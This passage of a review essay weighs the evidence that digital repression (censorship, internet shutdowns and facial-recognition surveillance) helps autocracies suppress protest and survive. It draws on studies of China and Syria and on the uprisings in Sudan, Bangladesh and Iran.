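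Frantz and Kendall-Taylor later repeated the claim in a chapter of Ogden and Hagen's *Digital Repression* (2023), a collection of short essays for policymakers and researchers. Citing the working paper, they write that their research shows digital repression "is making authoritarian regimes more durable". Their only figures are the 37 collapses among 91 dictatorships and the survivors' higher average scores. They do not mention that the survival finding is described in the working paper's abstract as statistically insignificant.

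The chapter is more careful about democracies than the essay. The essay links digital tools to backsliding (a slide towards autocracy) in fragile democracies, but the working paper includes democracies only for comparison, in averages of digital repression and capacity. The essay cites Freedom House's count of seven countries that fell from "free" to "partly free" between 2013 and 2018, against three that moved up, but that count does not connect the declines to technology. By 2023, Frantz and Kendall-Taylor were writing that "less is known" about democracies and that digital repression "may be facilitating" backsliding.

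They argue for the link by pointing out that governments can buy many of these technologies, such as cameras and data systems, to fight crime or terrorism and later turn them on their opponents. A weak democracy has fewer courts and watchdogs able to stop this. The argument is plausible but would be hard to test, because censoring critics is one way elected leaders dismantle democracy. Digital repression and backsliding would therefore rise together even if the technology made no difference to the outcome.

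## What other studies and later uprisings show

The cross-national study most similar to the tests by Frantz and colleagues found that internet censorship made little difference to protest. Research inside single countries gives their argument more support, particularly a study of facial recognition in China. But that research covers local unrest and killings in a civil war, so its findings may not apply to a dictatorship facing a national uprising.

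### Internet access, censorship and protest

Kuznetsova and Tolbert (2023), in *Modelling temporal dynamics*, used protest counts from the same Mass Mobilization Project to study whether protest grew as more people got online in 151 countries between 1990 and 2020. Two earlier studies had reached opposite conclusions about autocracies. Ruijgrok compared more than 130 countries and found more protest where a larger share of people used the internet. Weidmann and Rød compared 1,564 cities and found less protest where internet traffic was higher.

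Kuznetsova and Tolbert found that in non-democracies, a rise in the share of people online was associated with more protest between 1990 and 2010, but they could detect no link between 2011 and 2020. Mobile phone subscriptions still had a small positive link with protest after 2010. Over the three decades, ten more subscriptions per 100 people were associated with 0.12 more protests a year in a country near the autocratic end of V-Dem's democracy scale.

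They think governments caught up with the technology. Russia, for instance, left its internet fairly free until 2012 and began to censor it aggressively after the Moscow protests of 2011 and 2012, which people had organised partly on Facebook. Another, less political explanation may be that the students and activists most likely to organise a protest were among the first people online, so later users added less to protest.

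If censorship explains the change, internet access should produce less protest in heavily censored autocracies than in lightly censored ones. Kuznetsova and Tolbert tested this among non-democracies. In simplified form, their model is

log(expected protests) = a + b × A + c × C + d × (A × C) + controls

where A is internet access and C is a censorship score from V-Dem. The number d measures how far censorship changes the effect of access. It is statistically significant, but it makes almost no practical difference. More access went with more protest across most of the range of censorship, and by about the same amount.

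Even the direction of this small effect is unclear. The estimate of d is negative, and Kuznetsova and Tolbert interpret this to mean that censorship weakens the effect of access. But they also say that higher censorship scores mean a freer internet. Unless they reversed the scale before running the model, a negative d means that access increases protest less where the internet is freer, which is the opposite of their interpretation.

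They suggest two reasons why censorship achieved so little. Many people get around it with virtual private networks (VPNs), which route traffic through another country. Governments may also do better by flooding the internet with distractions and false information than by blocking content, although the study doesn't test this.

The result counts against the essay's claim about protest, but the study isn't a direct replication. Frantz and colleagues asked whether protest falls after a regime increases its digital repression, while Kuznetsova and Tolbert asked whether censorship changes what happens when more people get online. If censorship reduced protest by the same proportion at every level of access, d would still be zero.

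The measures differ as well. The V-Dem score that Kuznetsova and Tolbert used covers website filtering, shutdowns and attacks that overload a website with traffic. It leaves out social media monitoring, the part of digital repression that should let a government arrest organisers before a protest begins. Their main models also compare countries with one another, so fixed differences between countries can affect the estimates. Both teams count protests from press reports, so they miss protests that no journalist covered.

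### Censorship and surveillance alongside violence

Censorship may matter more once a government has started using force. Pop-Eleches and Way (2021), in *Censorship and the Impact of Repression on Dissent*, found that violence against protesters is riskier for a dictator where the media are fairly open, as in Ukraine in 2013 and 2014, because it tends to help the opposition. Violence is more likely to end protest where the government controls information, as in China in 1989, Belarus in 2006, Iran in 2009 and Russia in 2011. China had no public internet to censor in 1989, so the finding is about control of information in general.

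Belenkov (2021), in *Do Internet Penetration and Online Censorship Levels Affect Long-Term Repression Success*, found a more limited benefit from censorship. In the models where repression had any effect, weak repression combined with an uncensored internet led to more protest. Where many people were online, censorship removed this backlash, but weak repression still did not deter protest.

The best evidence on how surveillance changes violence comes from Syria. Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, argued that a government faces a trade-off in deciding whether to leave the internet on. Leaving it on lets the government watch people online and find out whom to target, which is most useful in areas it does not fully control. Shutting it off makes it harder for the opposition to organise, but the government loses this information and its violence becomes less targeted.

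Gohdes describes her test of this in a 2024 CPH Tech Policy Brief on her book *Repression in the Digital Age*. She built a database of state killings in Syria between 2011 and 2015. She then compared the daily number of killings during the seven nationwide shutdowns between 2011 and 2014 with the number in the week before and the week after. The government tended to disrupt the network when it launched large offensives.

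She also compared places with different levels of internet access. Killings tended to be highly targeted where the government provided access and monitored it, and more of them were indiscriminate where it slowed or cut the connection. Digital surveillance mattered less where the government had enough people on the ground to gather intelligence by traditional means. This fits the essay's argument that software can replace a large network of informants.

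It also fills a gap in the working paper, whose measure of violence cannot distinguish targeted killings from random ones. But it is a problem for the digital repression index, which adds monitoring and shutdowns together as if they were the same thing. In Syria, monitoring and shutdowns accompanied different kinds of killing, and a government can't read messages on a network it has switched off. A country's score could rise because the government is monitoring people more closely or because it has stopped monitoring them and shut the network down.

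Gohdes's evidence doesn't show that shutdowns cause indiscriminate killing. An army that plans to shell a town may cut off the town's internet as part of the same plan, and would have shelled it anyway. Syria was also in a civil war, and she studied killings there, not protest. Her global comparison is closer to the situation of most autocracies. It links nationwide internet disruptions to higher levels of state repression, and Frantz and colleagues found a similar link with their index.

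### Facial recognition and local unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence on AI surveillance, which the digital repression index doesn't measure. It combines two sets of records for China's prefectures, the level of government below the province. The first contains 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, which software extracted from news reports. Only about a quarter were protests. The rest were public demands, such as calls for material aid, and threats, such as to boycott something.

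The second set consists of government contracts. From almost three million, the researchers picked out about 28,000 between public security agencies and firms that make facial recognition software. In one, a municipal police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

Police buy more of this technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rises by one standard deviation (a measure of how spread out values are), contracts in the next quarter rise by about 0.2 standard deviations. Contracts rise only slightly before the unrest. This is good evidence that protest leads governments to tighten their controls. That reverse effect makes a case like Cambodia's hard to interpret.

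Beraja and colleagues therefore couldn't just compare unrest before and after a purchase. They used the weather instead, since it affects whether people gather and the police have no influence over it. From 18 weather measures, combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day, they predicted how much unrest each prefecture would have. They then examined whether favourable conditions led to less actual unrest where the police already owned more facial recognition. In simplified form,

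U(t) = b1 × F(t−1) + b2 × W(t) + b3 × (W(t) × F(t−1)) + controls + error

where U is unrest, F is the facial recognition that the police have bought so far, W is how favourable the weather is to unrest, and t is the quarter. If b3 is negative, the technology dampens the effect of the weather. The researchers also put other things in the place of F, to check that the result was specific to police purchases. The table gives their estimates of b3 with all controls included. The last column compares each one with b2, the effect of weather in a prefecture with an average amount of F.

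| One standard deviation more of | Estimate of b3 | Standard error | Reduction in the effect of weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | −0.266 | 0.125 | 28% |
| Police facial recognition combined with cameras | −0.640 | 0.223 | 68% |
| Facial recognition bought by other public bodies | −0.047 | 0.030 | 5% |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | −0.011 | 0.019 | 1% |

Only the first two estimates are statistically significant. High-resolution cameras without the software had no such effect. Purchases by bodies such as hospitals and schools also made little difference, which is evidence against the idea that well-run prefectures simply buy more technology and have less unrest. The first estimate has a wide margin of error, from almost no reduction to a reduction of just over half.

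Unlike the weather, purchases of facial recognition are not random, and police who buy it after unrest may also change their tactics in ways that don't appear in any contract. Beraja and colleagues checked two other explanations, the hiring of more police and the career ambitions of local officials, and neither explained the result. Police departments hired fewer people in the year after a purchase, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This partly supports the essay's claim that software lets a small staff do the work of a large one.

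The effect on total unrest is much smaller than these percentages suggest. In average weather, one standard deviation more of police facial recognition lowers unrest by 0.008 standard deviations in the basic model. That is about 0.15 fewer events per quarter, or roughly 6 percent of the prefecture average of 2.4. With all the controls, the reduction is less than 2 percent and no longer statistically significant. The technology seems to keep bad quarters from getting worse but to have little effect in ordinary ones.

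The study provides very little evidence about a national uprising. Beraja and colleagues left out the few events that took place at a national level. Their model also removes anything that affects all of China in the same quarter, so a wave of protest that rose everywhere at once would largely drop out of the comparison. Facial recognition helps police when they can identify the participants and arrest or frighten them one at a time. The study doesn't test whether it would still help with crowds in every large city, when the police can't arrest most of the people they recognise. Beraja and colleagues say they don't think China owes its stability mainly to AI.

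### Sudan, Bangladesh and Iran

Several of the heaviest users of digital repression have faced national uprisings since 2017, when Frantz and colleagues' data end. In their chart of average scores for nearly 90 regimes, Sudan's regime ranks eleventh, Iran's twelfth and Bangladesh's fourteenth, although the Bangladeshi average starts only in 2014.

Omar al-Bashir, who had ruled Sudan for almost 30 years, fell in April 2019 after months of mass protest. The army removed him, so a data set that allows only one cause for each collapse might record a coup. In Bangladesh, the government cut off the internet in July 2024 during student protests over job quotas, but the protests continued, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled the country in August. Tunisia's regime, which ranks third on the chart, had already fallen to protest in 2011.

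Iran's rulers have survived several uprisings. In *Digital protest can spread quickly, yet still be easy to stop*, Askari (2026) traces how their methods developed. During the protests of 2017 and 2018, the government blocked platforms and slowed connections. In November 2019 it shut down the internet nationwide for about a week while security forces killed protesters. According to Gohdes's policy brief, the shutdown served to hide the violence and to make witnesses censor themselves even after access returned. In 2022 the government relied on regional outages and app blocks, which it timed to coincide with protests.

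Protests spread across the country again in January 2026, and this time the government cut connectivity almost to zero. Askari argues that this worked by keeping people from learning how many others were protesting. Many Iranians hide their opposition out of fear, and they are more likely to join a protest if they know people elsewhere are protesting. During the shutdown, someone in Shiraz might know about a march nearby but not whether crowds were still out in Tehran or Mashhad.

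He contrasts this with the revolution of 1979, when opponents of the shah spread their message through mosques, bazaars and cassette tapes. Those channels were slow, but the shah had no single way to shut them all down. Gohdes points out that access to the global internet in Iran today depends on two organisations. A near-total shutdown also stops the VPNs people use to get around ordinary censorship from working, since a VPN needs an internet connection.

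Askari's argument is plausible, but the government was also shooting people. The Levant Files' *Darkness and Defiance* (2026) summarises a France 24 investigation that used witness testimony, leaked footage and satellite images. It describes security forces firing military-grade weapons into crowds during the blackout and arresting wounded protesters in hospitals. People may have gone home because they couldn't follow events in other cities, or because they were afraid of being killed. The shutdown makes it harder to find out which, because it limited what outsiders could see.

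The regime then survived a war and the death of its leader. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was dead by 1 March 2026, when Iranians in London were photographed celebrating the news (ARTICLE 19, *Together, we can release Iran's chokehold*). By mid-June the government had begun to restore internet access after an 88-day wartime blackout, according to Amjadi's *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (2026). Later that month, Habibinia's *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (2026) reported that connections were slower than before and that Instagram and TikTok were extremely hard to reach even with a VPN.

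The latest reports come from opponents of the government. Galestan (2026) cited a Tehran newspaper's report that a parliamentary committee was reviewing internet controls, in *Iranian Regime's Parliament Moves to Tighten Internet Controls* on 29 October. Novak (2026) wrote in *Iran Regime's Internet Restrictions Threaten Universities, Scientific Progress, and Young People's Future* on 6 November that the restrictions were harming research and teaching, and that rising costs were making access unaffordable for many people. The Islamic Republic's institutions were therefore still working months after Khamenei's death, much as Egypt's regime outlived Sadat.

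Iran fits the essay's claim about regime survival better than its claim about protest. Frantz and colleagues note that the country had protests every year from 2000 to 2017, and uprisings have continued since then despite increasingly harsh controls. The near-total shutdown came after the protests had spread, so it can't have prevented them.

These cases cannot establish the average effect of digital repression, because they include only regimes that faced uprisings. If surveillance stopped a movement in Turkmenistan before anyone protested, that case would be missing. An average effect also allows many exceptions. Even if the main estimate of Frantz and colleagues were exactly right, protest would still be common in regimes that increased their digital repression.

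The same is true of regime collapse. Of the 14 regimes with the highest digital repression scores, 12 were still in power at the end of 2017. If each of those 12 ran the average risk of collapse, 3.7 percent a year, about three would fall within seven years. If digital repression cut the risk to 2.5 percent, as the working paper's most favourable estimate implies for a one-unit increase in the score, about two would fall. With so few regimes, chance could easily produce a difference of one, so the falls of al-Bashir and Hasina are compatible with either level of risk.
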